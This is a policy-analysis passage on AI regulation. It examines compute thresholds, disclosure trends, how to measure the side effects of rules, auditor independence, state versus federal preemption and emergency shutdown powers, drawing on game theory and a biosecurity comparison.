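Several leading developers stopped publishing their models' training compute before reporting thresholds existed. OpenAI disclosed that it had trained GPT-3, in 2020, with about 3.1 × 10^23 operations, and Google published a figure of about 2.5 × 10^24 for PaLM in 2022. In March 2023, OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 gave neither the model's size nor its training compute, citing competition and safety. Google withheld the size of PaLM 2 two months later. President Biden's executive order set the first compute threshold that October. Thresholds could give developers another reason to withhold the figure, because publishing it shows everyone whether a model is above the threshold.

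Some developers kept publishing their compute figures. Meta disclosed the training compute for Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, days before the EU AI Act entered into force, even though the figure was well above the Act's threshold.

Developers now disclose less overall. Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers out of 100 on what they reveal, recorded an average of 58 in 2024 and about 40 in 2025. Training compute was among the subjects companies revealed least about. The two averages aren't fully comparable, because the researchers changed the questions and the list of companies. The decline also coincided with fiercer competition, so it can't by itself show what effect the reporting thresholds had.

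Trade secrecy explains the decline better. Rivals can use a model's training compute to estimate how much its developer spent and, together with the model's test scores, how efficient the developer's methods are. The largest developers gain little legally by hiding compute figures, because they already accept that the rules cover them. A firm near a threshold would have more to gain. If developers have also stopped publishing compute for models far below any threshold, the rules are unlikely to be the reason.

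Some companies feel strongly about protecting trade secrets. In December 2025, xAI sued to block a different California law, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of the data they train on. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the company's argument that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". But Sokhansanj, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, points out that OpenAI and Anthropic have posted their summaries, so a legal duty can evidently get some information out of companies that also have secrets to protect.

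### Whistleblowers and outside readers

Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California has no systematic way to verify whether developers keep their promises. It expects the state to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The Standard reports in *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* that the attorney general, Rob Bonta, is building a programme to hold AI companies accountable.

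SB 53 makes whistleblowing easier by protecting whistleblowers from retaliation and requiring an anonymous internal channel (National Law Review, *California's SB 53*, 2026). Anthropic's voluntary policy already provided an anonymous channel, so the protection from retaliation is the bigger change for its staff. That protection covers only employees who assess or manage the most serious safety risks. An engineer on another team who noticed a problem would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

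Outside groups have already compared the documents developers publish. The Midas Project compared OpenAI's framework with the safety report on a single model, and the Future of Life Institute compared several companies' frameworks with each other. Karnofsky hopes that once one company publishes good risk reports, such comparisons will press others to do the same. OpenAI and Anthropic published frameworks and safety reports before SB 53 required them, so the law didn't create most of this material, but it makes withdrawing it much harder. Outsiders still depend on the developer for the underlying facts. The Midas Project could show that OpenAI's framework mentioned certain safeguards, but it couldn't run OpenAI's internal tests to check whether GPT-5.3-Codex needed them.

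## How can side effects be foreseen and measured?

Outside groups can compare the documents that developers publish, but many of these comparisons start after a rule takes effect, when it is too late to record how developers behaved before. Lawmakers can learn much more if they predict likely side effects while drafting a rule and collect data before it takes effect.

### From a duty to a response

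In an impact assessment, officials predict what a rule will cost and how people will respond to it. Pandora Report's *Opportunity Cost Case Studies* (2018) assesses American biosecurity rules by looking first at a rule's direct costs, then at the indirect effects of those costs, and finally at the consequences for the country's biodefence aims. The same approach would work for a rule requiring AI models to be tested before release.

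Evaluating a model trained with 10^25 operations costs about €621,000, according to The Future Society's figures. To illustrate with invented revenues, suppose the tests also delay the European launch by a month. A company that would earn €30 million a month in Europe loses nearly fifty times as much from the delay as from the testing bill. One that would earn €100,000 a month loses little by waiting, but the tests cost it more than six months' revenue.

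These companies will probably respond differently. The large one has a reason to start testing earlier or to launch in America first, and its European customers may have to wait. The small one might train a smaller model or stay out of Europe, which would leave customers with fewer suppliers. An official who looked only at the cost of testing would expect the large company to do nothing and would miss the delay. The Commerce Department's 2024 estimate of 333 hours per company also left out such responses.

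An assessment can include only the responses its writers think of. In the 1990s, an official assessing the limits on encryption exports might have predicted lost sales, but probably not that attackers would exploit the weakened settings in 2015. Officials can at least make predictions specific enough to be proved wrong, such as "the average European launch delay will rise by less than two weeks". They would then know what to measure and when to reconsider the rule.

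### How a weak safety rule could backfire

A company's response can also depend on what it expects other companies to do. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, use game theory to show how a minimum safety standard could make AI products less safe. Their model has a general developer, which builds a base model, and a specialist, which adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. The events happen in this order:

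1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the general developer, the specialist or both.
2. The two companies agree how to share the revenue.
3. The general developer brings the technology to a safety level b0.
4. The specialist raises it to a final level b1.
5. The companies sell the product and share the revenue.

In the simplest version, revenue rises in proportion to final safety, and each company's cost rises with the square of the safety it adds. The profits are

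General developer: s × r × b1 − c0 × b0^2

Specialist: (1 − s) × r × b1 − c1 × (b1 − b0)^2

Here s is the general developer's share of the revenue, r is the revenue from each unit of safety, and c0 and c1 set how expensive safety is for each company. If r, c0 and c1 all equal 1 and the companies split the revenue equally, then without regulation each company adds 0.25 units of safety, giving the product 0.50 units in total. Each company receives 0.25 in revenue, spends 0.0625 and keeps 0.1875.

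Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist to bring the product's safety to at least 0.40, which is below its current level of 0.50. The general developer now knows that the specialist must reach 0.40 even if the base model has no safety work. If the general developer does none, it receives half of 0.40 and has no costs, so it earns 0.20 instead of 0.1875. It therefore stops investing, the specialist does the minimum, and safety falls to 0.40.

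The formulas give these results for other minimum levels:

| Minimum for the specialist | Safety of the base model | Final safety | General developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |

With an equal split, the rule backfires when the safety minimum is between 0.375 and 0.50. Below that range, the general developer would lose too much revenue by relying on the specialist. Above it, the rule requires more safety than the companies would have provided anyway. The specialist does worse whenever the minimum has any effect.

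Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this form, some minimum below the unregulated safety level will backfire for any revenue split that gives each company a share. The effect can be small. In their example, the companies bargain over the split after the regulator sets a minimum of 0.49, and safety falls only from 0.50 to 0.49. The general developer ends up with 88% of the revenue, and the specialist makes no profit.

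Regulating both companies can have the opposite effect. If the general developer must reach 0.50 and the specialist 1.00, final safety doubles and each company's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. Both would gain by investing more, but neither can trust the other to do so without a rule. Laufer and colleagues suggest this could help explain why some companies ask for regulation, which would be a more innocent motive than keeping out rivals.

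They also simulated 49,686 games in which the companies invest in performance as well as safety, and again found cases where weak rules for the specialist backfired. All these simulations used one basic set of costs and revenues, so they don't show how often such rules would backfire in real markets.

The result assumes that customers will pay more for safer products, that the general developer cares about the specialist's sales, and that the specialist can make up for missing safety work on the base model. The last assumption is plausible for a medical chatbot that gives careless answers, since the specialist can restrict what it discusses. It is much less plausible for a base model that can help someone design a weapon, because its developer may also sell access to people who never deal with the specialist. The model also assumes that everyone obeys the rule and that the general developer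 has no competitor with a safer base model.

Most compute rules apply to the base model's developer and require it to report rather than to reach a set level of safety, so the model doesn't predict that California's SB 53 will backfire. The model is more relevant to the EU's duties for high-risk systems such as hiring software. If a specialist builds such a system on a base model below the EU's threshold for systemic risk, the base model's developer might leave more of the safety work to the specialist. Nobody has shown that this has happened. A researcher could check by giving base models the same safety tests before and after the specialists' duties take effect.

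*Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) examines which penalties and thresholds would make developers comply with rules about how open a model must be, depending on how good the model was to begin with. An assessment based on one typical developer could therefore be wrong about both the leading developers and those trailing them.

### Trying out a draft rule

Officials can also test a draft rule with the companies that would have to follow it. The policy-testing programme Open Loop asks participants whether they understand a draft, whether it would achieve its aims, what it would cost to follow and enforce, and what unintended consequences it might have, according to its *How We Work*.

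Open Loop tested parts of the EU AI Act in June and July 2022 with Estonian ministries and Malta's Digital Innovation Authority, according to its *EU AI Act Program*. Its *Artificial Intelligence Act* reports that 62 participants from more than 50 companies commented on selected articles each week through an online forum. They discussed subjects including risk management, data quality and human oversight.

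This exercise provides little evidence about compute rules because it tested the Commission's 2021 draft, which had no compute threshold. Gomes de Andrade and Zarra (2022) disclose in *Artificial Intelligence Act* that Meta supports the programme. Meta has an interest in how the EU regulates AI, although the government partners may have limited its influence.

DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association, ran another exercise on the AI Act before it became law (*Sandboxing the AI Act*, 2023). Some participants worried that the Act would deter foreign investors and make it harder to work on high-risk AI in Europe. Participants also expected companies to find compliance easier in countries with stronger regulators. This last prediction is more useful because companies have less to gain by exaggerating it, and researchers could later check it by comparing countries.

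Both exercises mainly collected opinions. To learn about behaviour, officials could ask each developer to plan its next training run under two versions of a rule, one with a threshold of 10^25 operations and one with 10^26. If the size of the model differed between the two plans, officials could ask why. A developer might still exaggerate to get a lighter rule, but officials could compare its plans with what it later did.

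The AI Act also requires EU countries to set up regulatory sandboxes, in which companies develop and test AI systems for a limited time under a regulator's supervision. Draft common rules for the sandboxes were open to comment until January 13, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Regulatory Sandboxes*. That May, The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026) called it an open question whether sandboxes could promote either innovation or safety. A sandbox mainly tests a company's product, but the regulator could also record which duties take the most time. These records might understate the time the duties usually take, because companies get more official help in a sandbox than outside it.

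### Why the effects are hard to measure

Compute rules cover so few companies that a chance difference between covered and uncovered companies can look like an effect of the rules. Suppose three covered and three uncovered developers launch products in Europe, and the covered ones have the three longest delays. There are 20 ways to choose three companies out of six, so this would happen one time in 20 even if the rules had no effect. Counting each company's models separately adds less evidence than it seems to, because the same managers and lawyers may decide when all of a company's models launch.

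The technology also changes quickly, and a model's new abilities can delay its launch without any new law.

Several laws also apply to the same companies, and California's took effect five months after the EU's. A researcher can partly separate their effects by looking at models trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations, which are above only the EU's threshold. But a developer with another model above 10^26 has duties under California's law anyway, and may use the same procedures for everything it releases.

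Companies also act before a rule takes effect. The EU adopted its threshold in 2024, began to apply the duties in 2025 and could impose fines from 2026, so a researcher could plausibly date the rule's start to any of those years. If companies had already slowed their European launches by early 2025, a comparison that treats those months as normal will underestimate the effect. It will overestimate the effect if companies instead hurried models out before the deadline, because the earlier delays will look unusually short.

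### Comparing covered and uncovered models

Researchers often deal with rapid change by using a method called difference-in-differences. They measure how much an outcome changed for the people or products a rule covers, then subtract the change for similar ones it doesn't cover. Here is an example with invented figures for the average delay between a model's American and European launches:

| | Before the rule | After the rule | Change |
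|---|---|---|---|
| Covered models | 10 days | 60 days | +50 days |
| Uncovered models | 8 days | 28 days | +20 days |

Estimated effect: (60 − 10) − (28 − 8) = 30 days

The delay for uncovered models also rose, by 20 days, perhaps because of data-protection law or a shortage of computing power. The method assumes that these causes would have added the same 20 days to the covered models. A simple before-and-after comparison would instead attribute the covered models' full 50-day increase to the rule.

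This assumption, called parallel trends, could easily be wrong. Covered models are larger and more likely to handle images or video, so data-protection law might delay them more. If that law alone added 35 days to covered models and 20 to the others, the compute rule would account for only 15 of the 50 days. Researchers can check whether delays in the two groups moved together for several years before the rule. If they did, the assumption is more credible, but something else that affects the groups differently could still have changed when the rule began.

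Spillovers, in which the rule also affects uncovered models, would also distort the comparison. A company might send every model through the legal review it created for the covered ones. Suppose this caused 12 of the 20 extra days for uncovered models. Other causes would then account for only eight days, so the rule would have caused 50 − 8 = 42 of the extra days for covered models. The usual calculation would miss 12 of those 42 days because it counts them as part of the normal trend.

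A spillover can also make the estimate too large. Suppose a company launched its uncovered models five days earlier to keep European customers happy while they waited for the covered ones. The 30-day estimate would include those five days, and the true effect on covered models would be 25 days.

Britain is a useful comparison because it has similar data-protection law but no AI Act. If the gap between covered and uncovered models widened by 12 days there, a researcher could subtract those 12 days from the EU figure and attribute the remaining 18 to the AI Act. The estimate would be too low if companies treated Europe as one market and delayed their British launches because of EU law.

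Researchers also have to decide how to count models that never reach Europe. These have no European launch date, so a simple average of delays would leave them out, and a rule that made companies withhold their most affected models could seem to shorten delays. It is better to count such a model as delayed for at least as long as it has been on sale in America. Developers might also make some models smaller to avoid being covered, the behaviour that bunching studies look for, and this would change which models are in each group.

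### Event studies and availability audits

An event study compares an outcome just before and just after a date. It can show how quickly people reacted, but only if the event came as a surprise and nothing else important happened around the same time. The federal order to Anthropic in June 2026 was a surprise, but a strong Chinese model came out within days, which made it hard to attribute changes in usage to either one.

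*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) is an event study of how AI model releases affected interest rates on US government bonds. It found different effects for open and closed models, but open models also tend to be further behind the leading model and are more likely to come from China. The study therefore divided the releases by test score, distance from the leading model and other characteristics. None of these consistently explained the differences, though some unmeasured characteristic still could. A study comparing models covered by a rule with uncovered ones would have the same difficulty, because the two groups differ in more than their legal duties.

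Event studies often measure changes in share prices, but this method is unlikely to tell us much about compute rules. OpenAI and Anthropic have had no publicly traded shares for most of the period since 2023, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, is so large that the effect of compliance costs would be indistinguishable from ordinary price movements. A rule that cost a $2 trillion company $50 million should reduce its value by 0.0025%.

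An availability audit would record what customers can use. Testers in several countries would try the same models every week and note which features work, what they cost and whether the company asks for identification. They would need local phone numbers, payment cards and internet addresses, because companies may check all three. The audit would record delays directly, whereas GovAI had to reconstruct European delays from public sources. It would also catch features that a company removed without announcing it.

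An audit can't show why a feature is missing, and it can't detect a product that a company cancelled before launch. Testers could save the company's explanation for a missing feature at the time of the audit and later check it against launches in countries with different laws. They could also combine the audit with a difference-in-differences calculation, which would otherwise depend on launch dates that companies choose to announce.

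### What pathogen controls did to American research

Economists and policy researchers have measured the side effects of licensing rules for biological research. After someone posted anthrax spores to American politicians and news organisations in 2001, Congress tightened the rules on "select agents", the germs and toxins most suitable for weapons. Since 1997, laboratories that sent or received these agents had needed to register. The new laws extended this requirement to every laboratory that possessed them, and the government had to clear each person with access.

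Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, looked for the effects in scientific publications. They compared research on two select agents, the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus, with research on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium the rules didn't cover. Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*, gives their figures for the number of papers per million dollars of research funding. The last column follows from those figures:

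| | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Increase in funding per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | 17 | 3 | 5.7-fold |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 2.3-fold |
| *Klebsiella pneumoniae* | 26 | 17 | 1.5-fold |

Dias and colleagues concluded that the cost of select-agent research rose roughly twofold to fivefold. But the cost of *Klebsiella* research also rose by half, presumably for reasons unrelated to the rules. If the same causes also raised the cost of anthrax and Ebola research by half, the remaining increase was about 3.7-fold for anthrax and 1.5-fold for Ebola.

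The result for Ebola disappears if we compare absolute changes instead of proportional ones. Ebola research lost eight papers per million dollars and *Klebsiella* research lost nine, so on this measure the rules did no harm to Ebola research. Proportions seem more sensible, because *Klebsiella* researchers already produced nearly twice as many papers per dollar before the rules. Still, the Ebola finding is weaker than the anthrax finding, which holds on both measures.

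Interviews support the idea that the rules contributed. In Grant's *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, Elizabeth Casman, who led the study, says that some researchers told her the paperwork doubled the time their work took, and that research money went to guards, cameras and walls. An Army virologist recalled waiting about a month in 1998 for clearance to enter the most secure type of laboratory. By 2010, a new researcher needed six to nine months just to start training in a less secure one. However, the Army had added its own requirements to the federal ones.

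Other causes could explain part of the rise in cost. CIDRAP's *News Scan* (2010) notes that the researchers couldn't match funding to particular papers. Morse adds that they didn't account for the kind of research, the rising price of laboratory animals, or universities charging more of their scientists' salaries to grants. Funding for select-agent research also grew sharply after the 2001 attacks. Laboratories can take years to turn new money into papers, so papers per dollar would probably have fallen for a while even without new rules. These objections are reasonable, even though Morse helped lead the committee that designed the original 1996 framework and works for an agency that enforces the rules.

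Some of the harms people expected didn't appear. The number of papers on anthrax and Ebola rose, new researchers joined, and more institutions took part. Research didn't become concentrated in a few institutions that controlled access to the germs. But researchers left the field faster than *Klebsiella* researchers left theirs. American scientists wrote more papers with foreign colleagues about Ebola, but fewer about anthrax projects that didn't involve live, dangerous bacteria. The rules on possessing the bacteria are an odd explanation for that decline, since those projects had the least need to follow them.

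The benefits are even harder to measure. Morse cites a study that found no thefts among 727 incident reports from 2004 to 2010, and only one confirmed loss in 3,412 shipments. There are no comparable reports from before the rules, so we can't tell whether they prevented any thefts. In a later survey, 93.4% of researchers agreed that the agents should be regulated, which suggests that many who complained about the paperwork wanted to improve the rules, not abolish them.

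The closest parallel in AI would be a rule that allowed only approved researchers to study the most capable models. Reporting rules should have weaker effects, because nobody has to wait for clearance. But researchers could study both kinds of rule the same way, by measuring total output as well as cost and choosing a comparison field in advance.

### What to record before a rule begins

Researchers still have time to collect baseline data before some rules take effect. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, which leaves only weeks, but the audits in Illinois don't begin until 2028. Congress hasn't passed any of the federal bills. The following indicators would help detect the side effects most relevant to AI. Researchers can collect some of them from public sources, but others require cooperation from companies or regulators.

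| Possible side effect | What to record | Source | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models kept below a threshold | Training compute of models from half to twice the threshold | Developers' logs, checked against cloud providers' records | Engineers set budgets in round numbers |
| Late or missing European launches | Days from the American launch, for each model and feature | Weekly availability audit | Data-protection law or too little computing power |
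| Small developers leaving the market | Entries, exits and spending on compliance | Company registers and a yearly survey | Rising costs or stronger competitors |
| Fewer open-weight models | Share of new models with downloadable weights, by capability | Model-sharing websites | Companies can earn more by selling access |
| Models kept internal | Days from first extensive internal use to release | Confidential records from developers | Longer safety testing |
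| Legitimate customers refused | Rejections and successful appeals, by type of customer | Records from developers and cloud providers | More attempted fraud |
| Vaguer safety promises | Number of promises specific enough to break | Safety frameworks, read by two independent reviewers | New risks that companies don't yet know how to test |
| Less safety work on base models | Results on a fixed set of safety tests | Independent testers | Changes in training methods |

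## How can rules be corrected, and what do the corrections cost?

If the records show that a rule has delayed launches or driven out small developers, lawmakers can move the threshold, exempt more firms, change what triggers the duties or replace the rule. Each correction can have its own side effects, and firms that have already complied may have spent money on duties that no longer apply.

### Moving an outdated threshold

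The simplest correction is to change the compute threshold. The EU AI Act lets the European Commission amend its threshold of 10^25 operations through a delegated act, a regulation the Commission can adopt without new legislation. The European Parliament and the member states then have three months to object, which they can extend to six. The Commission has had this power since 2024 but doesn't appear to have used it.

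California gives its officials less power. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer by regulation. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the final bill replaced this with recommendations to the legislature. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must report each year on whether the thresholds are still appropriate, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Legislators can ignore the report, and Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* calls it an open question whether the department can persuade them.

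A yearly review is probably frequent enough if legislators act on it. Reason Foundation writes that algorithmic efficiency often doubles every 16 months. At that rate, the compute needed for a given capability falls by about 40% in one year and nearly 80% in three. If legislators took three years to vote on a new threshold, the old one would by then be almost five times as high as it should be. If efficiency doubles every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimated for language models, it would be about 23 times as high.

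A threshold that is easy to change is harder to plan around. Lowering it could impose legal duties that a developer hadn't budgeted for, while raising it would deprive the public of reports on some models. Each review also gives companies and governments another chance to lobby, as France and Germany have already done over the EU's threshold.

Lawmakers could instead make the threshold adjust automatically, for example by setting it at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. This should keep the number of covered models roughly steady. None of the main regimes uses such a threshold, and it would make a developer's duties depend on how much compute its rivals use. Suppose the largest run used 5 × 10^26 operations, so the threshold is 5 × 10^25. The law would then cover a smaller company's model trained with 8 × 10^25. If a rival finished a run of 10^27, the threshold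 would rise to 10^26 and the law would no longer cover the smaller company's model, even though it is as dangerous as before.

If a threshold moves with the leading developers' compute, a smaller company might not know where it is, since those developers rarely publish their figures. A regulator could collect the figures confidentially and announce one threshold each January for the whole year. Companies could then plan for it, but a moving threshold would still suit a law about the most advanced models better than a law about a fixed danger.

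### From training cost to revenue

Compute is only one possible basis for a threshold. According to Mondaq's *California Releases Comprehensive Report For AI Governance*, the expert report behind SB 53 covered four kinds, based on the developer, the cost of training, the model's performance, and the model's impact, such as how many people use it.

SB 1047 set thresholds for both training compute and training cost. Ball and Ramakrishnan explain in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that legislators added the $100 million cost threshold because, as compute prices fell, the bill would otherwise have covered many models behind the frontier. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, $100 million bought about 1.4 × 10^26 operations. If prices halve every 2.1 years, it buys about 2.8 × 10^26 after two years and 5.3 × 10^26 after four. The cost threshold therefore works like a compute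 threshold that rises as chips get cheaper. This spares small developers, but it also lets capable models escape the rule more easily, because better algorithms are meanwhile reducing the compute they need.

Training cost is also hard to define because several companies often contribute to one model, as Appenzeller and Perault (2025) point out in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*. If one developer spends $10 million fine-tuning a model that another developer spent $40 million pre-training, the law has to specify whether the first developer spent $10 million or $50 million. They put the final training run for a small DeepSeek model built on Meta's Llama at under $1,000, and all the research behind it at close to $1 billion.

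Appenzeller and Perault prefer a revenue threshold because a company with large sales can afford lawyers and auditors. They work for Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI start-ups and would benefit if they were exempt. They admit that a low revenue threshold would still cover start-ups, and criticise a Colorado proposal that set it at $5 million. They view a Texas proposal of $100 billion more favourably. But when they wrote, in May 2025, that threshold would have exempted both OpenAI and Anthropic, making it nearly useless for supervising frontier models.

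SB 53 dropped the cost test and reserved its heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue. A regulator can check revenue against a company's accounts, and because the law uses the previous calendar year's revenue, a company knows each January which duties apply. But a developer that grows from $400 million to $3 billion in one year keeps the lighter duties until the next.

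A revenue threshold creates another notch, and Brookings reports a concern that companies will organise their operations to stay under it. California makes this harder by counting the revenue of a developer's affiliates. But as National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains, the test uses gross revenue, so sales unrelated to AI count too. If Saudi Aramco trained a model above 10^26 operations, its oil sales would make it a large developer even if the model earned nothing. Counting those sales makes sense if the aim is to put the duties on firms that can pay for them, although the sales don't make the model more dangerous.

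The opposite error, placing too few duties on a well-funded company with little revenue, seems worse. Safe Superintelligence had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 and had no product to sell. A company like that could train an extremely powerful model and still have only the lighter duties. Counting investment as well as revenue would fix this, but it would also burden some of the start-ups that the revenue threshold was meant to spare.

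California also made compliance cheaper by removing duties. According to the law firm ZwillGen, SB 53 left out several SB 1047 requirements, including yearly outside audits, full shutdown capability and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to industry lobbying. Within a year of signing SB 53, Governor Newsom was asking officials whether to bring some of those requirements back.

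### Regulating the company instead of the model

Dean Ball, who later criticised the government's order to Anthropic, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, propose regulating at the level of the company. Their sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. A developer's duties could then extend to everything that makes its work risky, including how it vets staff and protects secret training methods.

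They argue that compute is becoming harder to count. Lawmakers have to decide whether repeated work counts twice when a training run fails and restarts from an earlier point, and whether running a model counts as training if it keeps learning after release. Two states with the same 10^26 threshold could decide differently, so a model could be covered in one state but not the other.

Compute thresholds also miss some small but capable models. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of OpenAI's September 2024 model o1-mini, which was almost certainly below SB 1047's threshold but could beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding. A company-based law would have covered it because OpenAI made it. Such a law could also address dangers from using two models together. A capable AI agent with little information about pathogens and a weaker model trained on dangerous biological data might each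 be safe alone, but someone could use both to make a weapon.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also want to avoid having to define what counts as a new model. SB 53 requires a report when a developer releases a new or substantially modified model, so someone has to decide how much fine-tuning is substantial. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest regular reports on any dangerous abilities the company has found, with extra reports on major decisions likely to increase capabilities substantially. The regular reports would help, but the extra ones would still require someone to define "substantially", which is no easier for a decision than for a model.

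American financial law already sets many duties according to an institution's size. The closest example in AI is a Michigan bill, described by Reason Foundation, that has no compute threshold and covers any entity that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model. DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final training run at about $5.6 million, so if its total spending was high enough, the bill would have covered DeepSeek even though V3 fell below both the EU's and California's compute thresholds. SB 53 is a hybrid that uses compute and revenue to decide who is covered and requires large developers to have a company-wide framework.

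Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that a company could stay under a spending threshold by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. They reply that banking and labour law already have ways to treat related firms as one, and that evasion would be obvious with only five to ten American firms at the frontier. They admit that they lack a very good answer for dangerous models from firms that spend too little to be covered.

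Appenzeller and Perault's reasoning implies that a spending test can treat a start-up with no sales like a large, established company, because start-ups have to spend heavily to catch up with the leaders. A $1 billion trigger would affect few start-ups, but lowering it to catch more of the dangerous models would affect many more. Neither a company's spending nor its revenue can show which models are dangerous.

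### Letting tests decide which models to restrict

In a two-stage design, developers must test models above a compute threshold, and only the test results determine which models face restrictions. This addresses the complaint that compute rules burden large but harmless models.

Suppose that 40 models exceed a threshold, four of them are dangerous, and restricting a model costs its developer €10 million in lost sales. Restricting all 40 would cost €400 million. Testing all 40 would cost about €25 million, at The Future Society's estimate of €621,000 per model, and restricting only the four dangerous ones would bring the total to about €65 million. The figures for restrictions and dangerous models are invented, and the example assumes that the tests are always right. The EU's law works somewhat like this. Developers must evaluate models that cross the 10^25 FLOP threshold, and the Commission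 can restrict a model later if it finds a serious risk.

Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if the law applies only to models with dangerous abilities, developers have a reason not to look for those abilities. A two-stage law reduces this problem by making tests for them compulsory, but a developer could still choose easy tests. Outsiders could do the testing instead, but Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that evaluators sign contracts with the companies whose products they examine. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who was behind two new California laws on auditors, says this can create a conflict of interest.

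In November 2026, an expert panel convened by Newsom recommended that California license auditors and revoke the licences of those that aren't independent or competent enough. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the panel also suggested that state officials might assign auditors to companies. An employee of the evaluation group METR had told a state Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs. Assigning auditors would relieve much of that pressure, because a company couldn't replace an auditor for being critical.

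Requiring auditors to be licensed could also create a queue. Suppose five licensed auditors can each evaluate four models a year, and developers release 20 covered models a year. If one auditor loses its licence, the others can evaluate only 16 a year, and after two years eight models are waiting. If developers need an audit before release, the shortage delays them just as a slow licensing office would. The panel also proposed a surcharge on auditors' fees to fund a public computing cluster, which would make each audit more expensive.

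The government also needs its own experts. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 people just before it gained its new powers. A team that size can probably keep up with a dozen developers, but at the high end of the forecasts for the end of 2028, each person would be responsible for eight or nine models.

### Aligning state laws or overriding them

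New York began with a quite different plan from California's. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). IAPP's *The new frontier* reports that an amendment introduced in January 2026 became law in March and brought New York closely into line with California. Developers can now use much of the same paperwork in both states, but New York gave up part of its stricter approach to make this possible.

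States that copy each other's laws also copy their mistakes. If 10^26 becomes a poor threshold, California, New York and Illinois will each have to change it, and their laws will conflict until all three do. The laws may diverge anyway, because Newsom's panel recommended cutting California's deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, while New York's is 72 hours.

That difference would be easy to handle, because a company that always reports within 48 hours meets both deadlines. Brookings expects companies to use the same safety practices nationwide, and KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) suggests the state laws could become a national standard in practice. Differences in who or what the laws cover would be harder to handle, since a company might have to track several definitions for every model.

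Many companies would rather have Congress set the rules. The San Francisco Standard's *Newsom signs AI safety law opposed by Meta, Google, OpenAI* (2025) reports that Meta, Alphabet and OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 and said they preferred uniform federal rules. Andreessen Horowitz's head of government affairs found some of the bill's provisions thoughtful but thought its biggest danger was the precedent for more states to regulate AI. Anthropic supported the bill and also wanted federal standards. SB 53 itself creates some uniformity within California by overriding conflicting city and county rules.

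The federal dispute is mainly about whether a national law should be a ceiling or a floor. A ceiling stops states from adding duties, which gives companies one set of rules. But if Congress chooses a bad threshold, no state can correct it. A floor sets minimum duties and lets states add more, so some differences between state rules remain. Americans for Responsible Innovation opposes making SB 53 the federal standard and quotes Newsom's remark that the bill "does a little, not enough".

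Three states have reached nearly the same rules without Congress, which weakens the claim that state regulation must produce chaos. If Congress acts, it could cause the least disruption by starting from the rules the states share. CSIS finds that the core elements of the state laws are already influencing a possible federal bill. A federal ceiling on state rules that imposed no federal duties would be much riskier, because it would remove the state reports without replacing them.

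### Licences that companies can plan for

Anthropic had no published criteria to follow when it received the federal order in June 2026. A licensing rule needs at least four safeguards to avoid this, and each has a drawback.

If officials publish their criteria, a developer can test its model before applying. But it can also aim just below the limit, as Nvidia did with its chips, and very detailed criteria might show attackers what officials don't check for. A deadline for the decision limits the wait, but lawmakers have to decide what happens if officials miss it. Automatic approval could let a dangerous model reach the public without a proper examination, while the deadline gives the developer little protection if the model is automatically refused.

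A developer who is refused a licence can learn from written reasons what to fix, though writing these is extra work for officials in a hurry. An appeal to someone outside the licensing office guards against error or favouritism. The appeal has to be quick to be useful, because a frontier model can be out of date by the time an ordinary lawsuit ends.

California is considering several of these protections for a power to shut down dangerous models. Under the panel's proposal, described in UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that humans would lose control of the model. A shutdown order would take effect immediately, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, lift the order once the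 danger had passed and investigate afterwards.

Under a similar federal rule, the Commerce Department might have had to consider blocking hacking requests before it cut off every foreign user of Fable 5. Anthropic could still have lost several days of business, because a judge with no technical training may hesitate to overrule officials in an emergency. The California proposal has no legal force unless the legislature passes it.

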